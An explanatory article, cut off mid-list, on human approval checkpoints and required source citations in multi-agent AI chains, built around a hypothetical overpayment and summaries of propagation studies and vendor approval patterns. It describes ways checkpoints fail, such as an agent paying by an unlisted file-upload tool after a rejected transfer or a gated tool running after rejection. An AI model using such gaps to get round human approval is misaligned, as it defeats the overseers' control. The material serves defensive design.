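# Human review and required source citations between AI agents

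## What goes wrong when one agent acts on another agent's output?

Human review and required source citations are two safeguards for systems in which AI agents pass work to one another. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools or passing work to other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, explains that the model usually sits inside ordinary software that turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. This software lets the agent query a database, change a file or send a payment.

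A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The upstream agent produces the output, and the downstream agent receives it and acts on it. The output is usually a condensed text. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress what each member has seen into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts the resulting loss of information among the basic drawbacks of dividing work between agents.

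Both safeguards apply when one agent hands work to another. At a checkpoint, work stops until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A citation rule lets the receiving agent use a claim only if it comes with a source that someone can look up.

Comparing such measures requires three rates. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it stops, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it stops. Suppose 2,000 claims reach a check and 100 of them are wrong. With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the check stops 80 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms are false even though both rates seem good. The survival rate for the whole chain is the share of upstream errors still present in the final output.

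### A misread payment limit

In a hypothetical case, a firm owes a supplier the maximum its contract allows, which is 48,000 euros. A reading agent misreports the limit as 84,000. A drafting agent, which never receives the contract, writes a payment memo from that report. A paying agent receives the memo and sends 84,000 euros, which is 36,000 too much.

At the first handoff, anyone with the contract open can easily see the error by comparing one number with one clause. The error is harder to see in the memo, where the drafting agent sets the sum against a project budget of 140,000 euros and adds that the payment takes up 60% of it and leaves 56,000. The arithmetic is right, so a careful reader who checks the memo for consistency will find that everything fits. Each match looks like a small confirmation, although the percentage and the remainder both depend on the same misread number. Once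 the payment is made, the bank record matches the memo too.

The false figure can also affect an output that doesn't state it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. By that test, an agent that writes "56,000 euros remain in the budget" has adopted the false figure, though a search for "84,000" would miss it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, observed that errors planted in financial reports became harder to detect as raw figures turned into derived ones and then into prose.

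### How the errors add up

Let a chain have n agents, let each introduce an error with probability p, and let a check with catch rate c follow each of them. An agent then leaves an uncaught error behind with probability p(1 − c). All n agents get through without one with probability (1 − p(1 − c))^n, so the chance of at least one uncaught error is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n.

With five agents and an error probability of 5%, this comes to 22.6% without checks and 4.9% with checks that catch 80% of errors. The table shows similar cases, all with p = 5%.

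| Agents in the chain | No check | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 39.7% | 18.2% |

The formula depends only on the product p(1 − c), so a check that catches 80% of errors lowers the risk exactly as much as cutting the model's error rate from 5% to 1%. Adding agents can cancel the benefit of checking. Ten agents with checks that catch half the errors are about as risky as five agents with no checks.

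*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a similar theorem for agents that work in parallel while a final agent combines their results. If nothing inspects the separate outputs, the chance of failure is at most n times that of a single agent. In the five-agent case above, the multiple is about 4.5. A single agent that reads, drafts and pays in turn can also go wrong at several points, so the theorem is not a reason to give one agent the whole job.

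Two of the calculation's assumptions are questionable. The first is that errors are independent of one another and of the check's misses. If the agents' own errors cluster in the same runs, fewer runs go wrong than the formula gives. The dangerous dependence is between an error and its check. If the scan of the contract is blurred and the checking program reads it with the same model as the reading agent, the program will probably misread it too, and its catch rate for this error will be near zero, whatever its average. The formula also assumes that no downstream agent notices and repairs an upstream mistake. Experiments can settle whether agents do this, at least for the kinds of task on which researchers have tried it.

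### Do unchecked chains correct themselves?

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, then produced a new answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

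In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both fell less in the two-agent chains, the hallucination score from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

What happened to individual claims between one agent and the next explains much of why an answer can contain less invention and yet be slightly less accurate. In 35.2% of transitions the next agent corrected a claim, and in 19.4% it weakened one. In 21.3% a hallucinated claim passed through intact, and in 7.3% it got worse. The next agent deleted a claim in 11.4% of transitions and overcorrected in another 3.8%, damaging or dropping a claim that had been right. An answer can therefore contain fewer false statements because it says less, which also removes some true ones.

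The order of the models, rather than the chain itself, may explain part of the fall. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, because LLaMA's overall hallucination score matches the third position's to six decimal places. If LLaMA scores lower on this measure anyway, putting it last would produce a fall even if working from earlier answers had no effect. A smaller analysis in the same paper varies the order, and some of the fall remains. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 in first place and 0.326 or 0.338 in last place, depending on which models preceded it. Working from earlier answers therefore probably does help, but by an amount closer to 0.08 or 0.09 than to the headline 0.15.

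This probably doesn't carry over very far to the payment case, because the conditions differ in an important way.

 

A later agent may catch an earlier agent's mistake about photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, because every model has learned a good deal about those subjects. But if the mistake is about the payment limit in a private contract, which no model has learned, a drafting agent that receives only "84,000" and not the contract has no way to correct it.

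Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, and tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent adopted the false notice, and some of those teams included reviewers or quality testers. The error became harder to correct over time. When the researchers intervened at the second message step, an average of one round of work already contained it, and at the sixth step, 3.9 rounds did. Models follow their instructions more readily than another agent's remarks, so this design favours spread, and the result is better evidence that errors can spread this way than of how often they do. In the chain that Singh and Pawar studied, 60.7% of planted errors survived when there was no check, so the agents corrected some errors on their own, but fewer than half.

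Stronger models may not remove the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models in a group reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to more capable models producing more persuasive rationales, which make the next model more likely to defer.

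Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. They reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nothing compared their outputs, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. Those factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, inferred from the length of the agents' logs, and are easy to misread as increases in the failure rate. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Results also varied widely by task. Central coordination raised performance on financial analysis by 80.8%, while agents working separately lowered it by 70.0% on a planning game.

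### Inherited mistakes, misread messages and false agreement

The arithmetic treats all errors alike, but they have different causes and need different remedies. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes of agent teams within a single organisation, four of which are relevant to handoffs. Their examples are constructed scenarios, which help distinguish the mechanisms but don't show how common each one is.

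The payment case is an inherited mistake, which the Gradient Institute report calls a cascading reliability failure. In the report's similar example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the agents for purchasing, production and transport each plan correctly for ten times the real demand. Language models are prone to this because their abilities are uneven. An agent can analyse a market well and still misread a bar chart, so the quality of the rest of its report is a poor guide to whether any one figure is right.

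Correcting a false premise later may not undo its effects. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) examined this within the work of one agent, where steps take the place of handoffs. They took 141 failed attempts at questions about proteins, replaced false claims with correct ones and let the agent continue. Where the fault was a factual error, 13 of 36 attempts then reached the right answer (36.1%). Where the agent had found the right evidence but connected it wrongly to the answer, 33 of 68 did (48.5%). The counts are too small to make much of the difference between the two groups, but in both, more than half of the attempts still failed after the correction.

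A misread message is a different fault, because the upstream agent has made no mistake. In the Gradient Institute's scenario, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and an agent that writes public announcements tells residents that power is back to normal. The surge in demand then causes a second blackout. In the payment case, the reading agent might correctly report a limit of 48,000 euros that applies to the whole year, and the drafting agent might treat it as a limit on each invoice. Someone would have to read the clause to catch the error, because the number itself matches the contract.

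False agreement occurs when several agents agree but together provide less evidence than they seem to. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Agents built on the same or similar models may share a weakness and fail on the same input without communicating, as when five fraud detectors all miss one pattern and their agreement is mistaken for confidence. Agents that do exchange messages may instead adopt whichever view was stated first or most confidently. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that shared memory can prolong the effect, because an unverified claim is stored and later used as a premise. If a second agent also misreads the blurred contract and reports 84,000, the firm has two reports but still only one piece of evidence.

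A checkpoint addresses these failures by adding judgment from outside the chain. Someone in the accounts department may remember what none of the agents knows, that this supplier has never received more than 50,000 euros, or may know that limits in such contracts run by the year. How much the checkpoint helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who receives only the memo is in the same position as the paying agent, with a consistent document and nothing to check it against.

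A citation rule requires the reading agent to pass on the figure with the clause it came from, and the drafting agent to include that reference in the memo, so that a person or program at any later handoff can check the contract and find 48,000. The rule also exposes false agreement, since two reports that cite the same clause visibly rest on one source. But the rule doesn't correct errors by itself. The reading agent can cite the right clause for the wrong number, and until somebody checks the contract, the citation only makes 84,000 look more trustworthy.

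## How is a human checkpoint between agents built?

In the payment case, a checkpoint could sit between the drafting agent and the paying agent. When the memo is ready, software pauses the run, saves the work so far and shows a request to someone in the accounts department. The bank receives nothing until that person answers.

Developers rarely build a checkpoint from scratch. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, documents a function called "interrupt" for this purpose. A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes, and the developer calls the function in the node that should wait. When the run reaches that call, LangGraph suspends the run, saves its state (normally in a database) and passes the request to the surrounding program, which can show it to a reviewer. LangGraph then waits with no time limit. The program must return the answer with the saved run's identifier,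 which LangGraph uses to find the state. If the program sent a new identifier, LangGraph would start an empty run.

After the reviewer answers, LangGraph runs the whole node again from the beginning. A node that enters the 84,000 euros in the ledger and then pauses for approval will make a second entry when it resumes, so LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause. Even then, if the node sends the money and crashes before it finishes, a retry will send it again unless the bank's system recognises the repeat.

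*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a way to pause for approval without repeating finished work. For agents that work by writing and running code, the developer marks which operations need approval. The software records the operation and its arguments, such as the payee and the amount, and stops before carrying it out. Once a person approves, the same code runs again, but the software takes the results of completed operations from a log. For longer waits, Cloudflare offers an approval step that can hold a task for months without keeping an agent running.

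The reviewer's choices also depend on the software. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* documentation describes a ready-made component that gives the reviewer four ways to answer a proposed action. "Approve" runs the action unchanged, "edit" runs it with the reviewer's changes, and "reject" stops it and returns the reviewer's comment to the agent. "Respond" sends the agent the reviewer's message in place of the tool's result, which suits questions the agent has asked the reviewer. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. If a reviewer responded to a payment request with "wait until Monday", the agent might record the invoice as paid.

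None of the four lets a reviewer ask for more evidence before deciding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on agents that write software, includes this among the powers a reviewer needs. With LangChain's component, the closest a reviewer can get is to reject the payment with the comment "show me the clause" and wait for a new request.

### Plans, handoffs and actions

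A reviewer can approve the agents' plan before they start, the content of a handoff, or a single action such as a bank transfer. In the payment case, the plan would be to read the contract, draft a memo and pay the maximum. A reviewer would rightly approve that plan, because the misreading happens later. Plan approval is more useful when agents set out to do too much, such as settling all the supplier's open invoices when the firm wanted to pay only one.

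A human reviewer can approve the reading agent's memo before the paying agent receives it, when the misread figure is easiest to spot. A reviewer who approves the transfer can check the exact amount and account, including anything the paying agent changed after receiving the memo, but may see none of the contract.

The agents don't always have to stop while the reviewer decides. With parallel review they keep working, but Jarmak points out that a rejection may then arrive after other steps have built on the rejected one. If everything stops instead, one doubtful invoice holds up unrelated work. The design therefore has to specify what pauses. The paying agent could prepare the letter to the supplier and handle other invoices while the transfer waits, since the firm can discard the letter if the reviewer rejects the transfer.

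In a third arrangement, nobody reviews the work at the time, and an auditor later checks a sample. This cannot stop a wrong payment, but it may help the firm recover the money, and it shows how many errors get past the other controls.

### What sets off a checkpoint

The type of action and the sum at stake are the easiest triggers to program. In LangChain's component, the developer lists the tools that need approval and can add a condition so that the run pauses only for, for example, payments above 10,000 euros. This condition is weak in a chain of agents because it tests a figure that the agents supply. An agent that misread a limit of 900 euros as 9,000 would overpay tenfold without triggering a review. The threshold limits the loss on each unreviewed payment but not the number of such payments.

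Reversibility is a better guide for actions that have no price. Jarmak lets agents restart a service without asking but requires confirmation every time before they delete a code branch. Jarmak thinks irreversible actions with wide effects should always need human approval, however good the agents' record becomes.

For other actions, a firm can relax the trigger as evidence accumulates. Jarmak recommends doing so for one type of action at a time, because an agent that has performed hundreds of faultless restarts may still be unable to replace a password safely. The firm also has to count corrections separately from approvals. If a reviewer corrects the amount on every payment and then approves it, the approval rate is 100% even though the system would have paid the wrong sum every time.

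Relaxing a trigger should itself require approval. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sorts changes to agents into three tiers. Minor rewording of an agent's instructions needs only automated tests, a new tool also needs a colleague's review, and greater autonomy needs approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. Raising the payment threshold from 10,000 to 50,000 euros would belong in the top tier. AWS warns against requiring human sign-off for every change because this slows the work and gives people a reason to bypass the process.

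An agent's reported confidence is a poor trigger for human review on its own. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that how an answer sounds does not reliably indicate whether it has support. A program can instead ask the model the same question several times and call a reviewer when the answers differ. But this misses errors that the model makes consistently, as it may with a blurred scan.

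Random sampling can find errors that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments and the triggers stop 50 of them. An auditor checks 100 of the other 950 at random and finds 2 wrong. The best estimate is that 19 of the 950 are wrong, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to more than 60.

### Making the answer binding

An approval protects the firm only if the bank receives what the reviewer approved. When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the node that paused. If that node also drafts the memo, the model will draft it again after the approval and may produce different text. The paying agent could then receive a memo that no person has seen. Drafting the memo in an earlier node avoids this, because LangGraph then loads the finished text from the saved state.

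A more general remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the account, the amount and the memo. Changing any character changes the code. The software stores the code with the approval, and just before the transfer the payment service computes it again and blocks the transfer if the two codes differ. Jarmak requires a new review only when a change alters what the reviewer authorised. A firm might therefore leave the memo's wording out of the fingerprint so that correcting a typing error doesn't require a second approval, but this is safe only if no agent acts on the wording.

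The record of the decision should include the fingerprint or a copy of the request. The sample audit table in Cloudflare's guide has columns for the task's number, the decision, the person, the time and the reason, but none for what the reviewer saw. The sample approve button also records the approver's name as "admin", no matter who presses it. A firm that copied both would have to reconstruct who approved a request and what they saw.

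Circumstances can change even if the content stays the same, so LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause. For a payment, this would mean checking that the supplier still uses the same account and that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime. If something relevant has changed, the old approval should lapse. When an outside system handles approvals, LangChain requires a new job for a changed request and doesn't allow developers to add the change to the old job when the run resumes.

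Rejecting one tool call may not stop the action, because an agent may have several ways to do the same thing. LangChain's component pauses only for the tools on its list. If the list includes the single-transfer tool but omits the one that uploads a file of payments, then after a reviewer rejects a transfer, the agent can still upload a file containing the same payment. The block is therefore safest in the payment service itself, which can refuse any transfer without a valid approval.

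Even a listed tool can run after a rejection. LangChain's component checks the trigger condition again when the run resumes, and if the condition no longer holds, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. For example, a rule might pause any payment above half the project budget. The 84,000-euro payment exceeds half of the 140,000-euro budget, so the run pauses and the reviewer rejects the payment. If a colleague raises the budget to 200,000 euros before the run resumes, the payment is now below half and is made despite the rejection. A condition that depends only on the payment amount would still have held.

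If nobody answers an approval request, the software should treat it as refused. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the software sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Another example waits up to seven days, then stops the task with an error if no approval has come. Cloudflare's simplest example doesn't check for approval before continuing. If an expired request returns an empty answer, as the example with the check implies, the simplest one would process an expense after a week even if nobody had reviewed it.

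AWS allows automatic approval after a timeout for low-risk changes to agents and sends riskier ones to a second approver. Automatic approval is reasonable for a setting that the firm can quickly restore, but much less so for a bank transfer. Urgent payments may still need a way to bypass the checkpoint. Jarmak would allow this only with a lasting record of who used the bypass, why, for what, on what evidence and what follow-up is due, because people under pressure will otherwise treat the checkpoint as optional.

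### A bad request and a good one

The sample approval card in Cloudflare's guide shows an amount, a description and the name of the requester. For the payment case it would look like this:

> 84,000 euros
>
> Supplier payment, contract maximum. Takes up 60% of the project budget and leaves 56,000 euros.
>
> Requested by: drafting agent
>
> Approve / Reject

Like the memo, the card gives the reviewer nothing to check the figure against. Cloudflare itself advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, with all its arguments. That would add the supplier's account number but still not the clause. A better request has two steps:

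A human checkpoint can have two steps, as in this example of a payment to a supplier. The reviewer first sees an image of clause 7.2, taken directly from page 9 of the scanned contract, and enters the most the firm may pay under that clause and for what period. Only then does the reviewer see the proposed action, a transfer of 84,000 euros to the supplier's account ending in 4471, with a warning that the firm may be unable to recover the money. The screen shows the reviewer's limit of 48,000 euros beside the agents' limit of 84,000 euros. It also shows that the reading agent took the agents' figure from the scan, that the drafting agent has not seen the contract, and that earlier payments under the same contract have not yet been checked. The reviewer can approve the transfer, change the amount, reject it, or ask for more evidence. Approval covers this account and this amount only, and if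 nobody answers by 17:00 on Friday, the firm will not pay.

The image has to come from the file itself, because an agent that misread the number might well repeat the mistake when it quotes the clause. The question about the period would also reveal whether an agent has treated a yearly limit as a limit on each invoice.

Jarmak recommends this kind of specific question because a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. Jarmak also wants an urgent request to include the system's recommendation, but elsewhere wants reviewers to form their own judgment before they see one. Showing the clause before the proposed payment satisfies both. The software can also withhold the approve button while the two figures differ, so a careless click cannot release the money.

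### Can the reviewer change the outcome?

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Jarmak uses four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024) to fill that gap. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action (causal power), be able to get the necessary evidence before the action takes effect (epistemic access), and be free to exercise judgment (self-control). The reviewer must also intend and be prepared to look for the risk in question (fitting intentions).

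An accounts clerk who can cancel the transfer has causal power but lacks epistemic access if the clerk can read only the memo. A quota of 200 approvals an hour would take away self-control. A clerk who thinks the job is to check budget codes also lacks fitting intentions, at least for contract limits. The firm would still have a signature for every payment. Jarmak calls such a control "compliance theater" because it matches the written policy without reducing the risk. It may also shift the blame to the clerk, who had the least power to prevent the error.

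Jarmak's approval queue, which was supposed to hold decisions for a person, failed an audit. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and commands could be executed without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. Engineers call this failing open. In another of Jarmak's systems, a program was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking them when a single file was missing. Two cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it can occur even when the developer is trying to build effective controls.

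Jarmak recommends looking for such faults by breaking the checkpoint on purpose in a test environment. For the payment chain, a developer would connect the agents to a dummy bank, switch off the approval service and see whether any money moves. The developer would then reject a payment, let one expire, change one after approval and reuse an old approval, each time trying every tool that can reach the bank. An instruction to the paying agent to ask before it pays would fail this test, because nothing stops the agent if it ignores the instruction.

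The four conditions are supported mostly by argument. Jarmak rates the evidence on human checkpoints as directional only, and no study in the monograph measures whether checkpoints that meet all four conditions stop more errors. The strongest warning comes from Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies prescribe. Jarmak limits that conclusion to reviewers who lack the means to verify what they review. Code reviewers can inspect the exact change and run tests on it. Someone reviewing a payment request with the clause attached is in a similar position, because they can largely settle the question by reading one document.

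### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

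The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
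- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These overlap with Jarmak's conditions, especially causal power and epistemic access. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it. A checkpoint is one way to comply. A firm could also rely on monitoring and a stop button if these suit the risk.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a checkpoint in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces from a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before the user acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. An agent chain that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so a firm running one could use Article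 14 as a model but would probably not be bound by it.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

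## How does a citation rule between agents work, and what does it change?

In the better of the two payment requests, the reviewer could stop the transfer because the screen showed clause 7.2. A citation rule requires the reading agent to cite this kind of evidence whenever it passes on a figure, whether or not a person will check it. As with a checkpoint, software has to enforce the rule, because an agent can ignore an instruction.

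At each handoff, the software works through these steps:

1. Split the message into single claims.
2. Look for a provenance record with each claim. The record holds the source, the supporting passage, the support status and the agents that have handled the claim.
3. Open the source to check that it exists.
4. Search the source for the passage.
5. Judge whether the passage, read by itself, establishes the claim.
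6. Accept the claim, mark it as unsupported, return it to the sender or send it to a person.

Splitting matters because one sentence can mix a false claim with a true one. "The contract allows 84,000 euros a year, which leaves 56,000 in the budget" contains a misread number and a correct subtraction, and a check on the whole sentence might pass it because the arithmetic works. Xie and colleagues use a language model for the splitting, but a bad split can change a claim. If it drops "a year", the software will test a limit that the agent never reported.

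Some claims, such as "the manager wants this paid by Friday", are about the task rather than the outside world. The source for that claim is the manager's message. Requests and proposals need no source, because they don't assert anything.

Opening a file and searching it for a passage takes little computation and gives an exact result. The search can ignore spacing and capital letters but must compare every digit. A scanned contract is harder to search because the software first has to turn the image into text and can misread it.

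A model or a person must judge whether a passage supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, treats support as a relation between two texts. A checker can judge it by reading only the passage and the claim, provided the firm has decided in advance how strong the support must be. Suppose a contract caps payments at 4,000 euros a month. A lenient checker would accept this as support for a yearly limit of 48,000 euros, while a strict one would ask the agent to record the multiplication.

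Where the software sends a claim should depend on the test results. If the record, the source or the passage is missing, the software returns the claim to the sender with the reason, because the sender can probably fix the problem. It also returns a claim that the passage contradicts. If the passage neither establishes nor contradicts the claim, the software can pass it on labeled "unsupported", as long as no agent acts on it. A person should make the decision if the sender has failed several times or if an irreversible action depends on a claim that the sources don't settle.

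### The record for the payment case

The table shows two records from the payment case after the software tested them. The drafting agent calculated the remaining budget from the reading agent's figure.

| Field | Payment limit | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The firm may pay the supplier up to 84,000 euros a year | 56,000 euros remain after the payment |
| Source | Supplier contract, page 9, clause 7.2 | Budget sheet, and the payment-limit claim |
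| Passage | "The client shall pay no more than EUR 48,000 per calendar year" | "Project total: EUR 140,000" |
| Calculation | None | 140,000 − 84,000 = 56,000 |
| Support status | Contradicted by the passage | Unsupported, because the payment limit failed |
| Agents so far | Reading agent | Reading agent, drafting agent |

The second record names the first as a source. Once the payment limit fails, the software can follow this link and withdraw every figure that an agent calculated from that limit, including those that a search for "84,000" would miss.

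It also matters who fills in each field. Wang and colleagues distinguish between records logged by the surrounding software, judgments made afterwards by a model or a person, and declarations made by the agent. They consider declarations the weakest, because an agent can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. In the payment case, the software should therefore log the file and the list of agents and copy the passage from the file, and a separate checker should set the support status. The reading agent only has to make the claim and point to the clause.

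More detailed logging cannot replace the checker. A log can show that the reading agent had the contract open when it wrote "84,000", but not what the clause allows.

The firm also has to decide what counts as a source. If the drafting agent may cite the reading agent's report, the figure of 84,000 euros will pass every test, because the report exists, contains the number and clearly states it as the limit. Xie and colleagues prevent this by having their system trust only claims it has already confirmed and evidence from designated verification tools. In the payment case, the designated source would be the signed contract.

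### What can be wrong with a cited claim

A reference after a claim shows only that the agent named a source. Wang and colleagues distinguish naming a source from four other conditions, which the payment case can illustrate.

| Condition | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation presence | Does the agent name a source? | The memo refers to clause 7.2 |
| Relevance | Does the source concern the same subject? | Clause 7.1 sets payment dates but no limit |
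| Support | Does the passage establish the claim? | Clause 7.2 establishes a limit of 48,000 euros |
| Contradiction | Is it impossible for both to be true? | Clause 7.2 and a claimed limit of 84,000 euros |
| Omission | Was there evidence that the agent left out? | An amendment in the same folder lowers the limit to 40,000 euros |

An agent makes a citation error when it cites a source that doesn't support its claim, and leaves an attribution gap when a source supports the claim but the agent hasn't cited it. The difference matters for step 6 because adding a reference fixes an attribution gap, whereas a citation error may mean that the claim itself is wrong.

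Recording only where a claim came from isn't enough, because that record can be accurate even when the claim is wrong. The agent did produce the incorrect figure of 84,000 euros by reading clause 7.2.

Two different figures can both be correct if they apply to different periods, so the record needs a date or period. For example, the limit could have been 40,000 euros last year and 48,000 euros this year. Under the survey's definition, new evidence that conflicts with an earlier claim invalidates it only if the evidence is at least as authoritative as the basis for that claim. A signed amendment could replace clause 7.2, but an email from the supplier asking for 84,000 euros could not.

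Omission is the hardest condition for a citation rule to detect. If an agent reports 48,000 euros and cites clause 7.2, the claim passes every step, even if an amendment has since lowered the limit. The software could list the documents it gave the agent that support nothing in the message, but that list would include every page of the contract that was safe to leave out. A narrower search, such as one for later documents that mention clause 7.2, would be more useful, but it would still miss an amendment that nobody had put in the folder.

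### Do records survive a chain of agents?

A downstream agent can use a record only if the record reaches it intact. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims from FEVER, a collection of statements for fact-checking against Wikipedia. They chose claims that the available evidence could neither confirm nor refute, and passed each one through five agents in sequence. Each agent had to write a concise "verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence.

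The agents ran on five small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In one arrangement, the same model filled all five positions, and the researchers tested each model this way. In the other, each claim went from Qwen to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. They ran each claim three times with different random seeds. The reported percentages imply about 500 claims.

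In the text-only condition, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other condition, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim and these fields in a fixed format. A separate language model compared each output with the original claim and counted the two as equivalent if each followed from the other. The table gives the percentage of equivalent outputs after each agent.

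| After agent | Same model, text only | Same model, with records | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.73% | 98.07% | 93.53% | 100.00% |
| 2 | 68.91% | 97.25% | 90.33% | 100.00% |
| 3 | 65.84% | 97.13% | 79.27% | 100.00% |
| 4 | 63.99% | 96.97% | 41.60% | 95.80% |
| 5 | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |

Agents also added much less unsupported material when they had the records. The researchers split each output into small statements and counted those that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. In the fifth and final agent's output, the records reduced the average share of these statements from 31.1% to 2.1% with a single model and from 59.0% to 2.9% with mixed models.

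Repeated passing caused only part of the change in the text-only chains. When every agent used the same model, about two thirds of the total loss had happened after the first agent. In the mixed chain, more than half of the loss happened at the fourth step, where Mistral took over. Because the order of the models never varied, Cao and Dou cannot tell whether Mistral was the cause or whether any model would have done poorly with the same text.

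Not every change is a mistake. Without records, 20.67% of the mixed chain's final outputs contradicted the original claim, compared with 2.07% with records. The original claims lacked evidence, so some of those contradictions may have been true. A model asked for a verified summary might well correct a false statement, as agents often did in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiments. The scoring counts such a correction as a failure to preserve the claim, so some of the measured improvement could come from agents making fewer corrections.

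The format may explain another part of the improvement. An agent filling in a claim field can easily copy the claim it received. For the first three agents in the mixed chain with records, the average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, which suggests that they copied it almost word for word. A third group of agents, using the same format but without information about sources or support, would have shown how much the format contributed. Cao and Dou did not test the parts separately and leave this to future work.

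They also say that their framework does not verify or block claims. An unsupported claim reached the fifth agent unchanged, and it still had its label if the agents had kept the record. In the payment case, the figure of 84,000 euros would likewise arrive unchanged. This would make the error easier to trace than if the figure had become "most of the budget", but it wouldn't stop the payment. The experiment didn't measure whether agents are less likely to act on a claim labelled "unsupported".

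The records survived less often than the claims. Mistral preserved the meaning in 95.80% of its outputs but the complete record in only 64.60%. To count as complete, an output had to be in the right format and reproduce the support status, source, evidence and history. A single wrong entry made the record incomplete, so some of the failed records may have lost only part of their history and kept the warning that the claim had no support.

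Granite, the last model in the chain, then kept 99.93% of records complete, but the test compared each record only with what Granite had received. The figure therefore doesn't show that Granite repaired earlier faults. At most 64.60% of the records can have come through all five agents without a fault. For the single-model chains, the figures for the five steps imply that between 52% and 84% of records came through without a fault, or about 60% if faults at different steps were independent.

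A safer design would prevent agents from editing the record. The software could store it under an identification number and attach it again at every handoff, so no agent could mistype the source or drop the label. If an agent changed the claim's wording, the software would test the new version as a new claim.

### Stopping claims between agents

The system that Xie and colleagues built does verify and block claims. It is a layer of software that intercepts every message between agents and splits it into claims. It then compares each one with a network of earlier claims, which also records who made them and when, and which ones support or contradict each other. The researchers call this network a lineage graph. A claim gets one of three labels:

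- Green: the claim follows from claims that the system has already confirmed, so it passes and counts as confirmed too.
- Red: the claim contradicts a confirmed one. The system holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- Yellow: the claim does neither.

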